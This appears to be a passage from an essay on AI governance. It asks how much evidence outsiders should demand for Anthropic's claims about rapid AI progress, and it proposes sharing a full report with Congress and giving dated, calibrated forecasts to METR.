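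How much evidence outsiders should demand depends on what action it would justify. Anthropic's plans include recording critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both people and AI systems, and publishing risk reports for outside review. If the company does these things too early, it mostly wastes its own money, so outsiders have little reason to demand proof first. They would have much more reason if it used an unpublished forecast to argue that a model was safe to release, or that a government should restrict its competitors. Outsiders also can't treat the company's announcement of rapid progress simply as an admission against its own interest, because such progress may attract investors as well as worry them.

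Legislators could see the evidence without publishing it, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand the full report. Anthropic could also give METR a dated forecast, such as a 70 per cent chance that its benchmark index will rise at twice the old rate over the next year. It could let METR publish the forecast once it is too old to help competitors. After ten or twenty forecasts, outsiders could see how often those given a 70 per cent chance came true.
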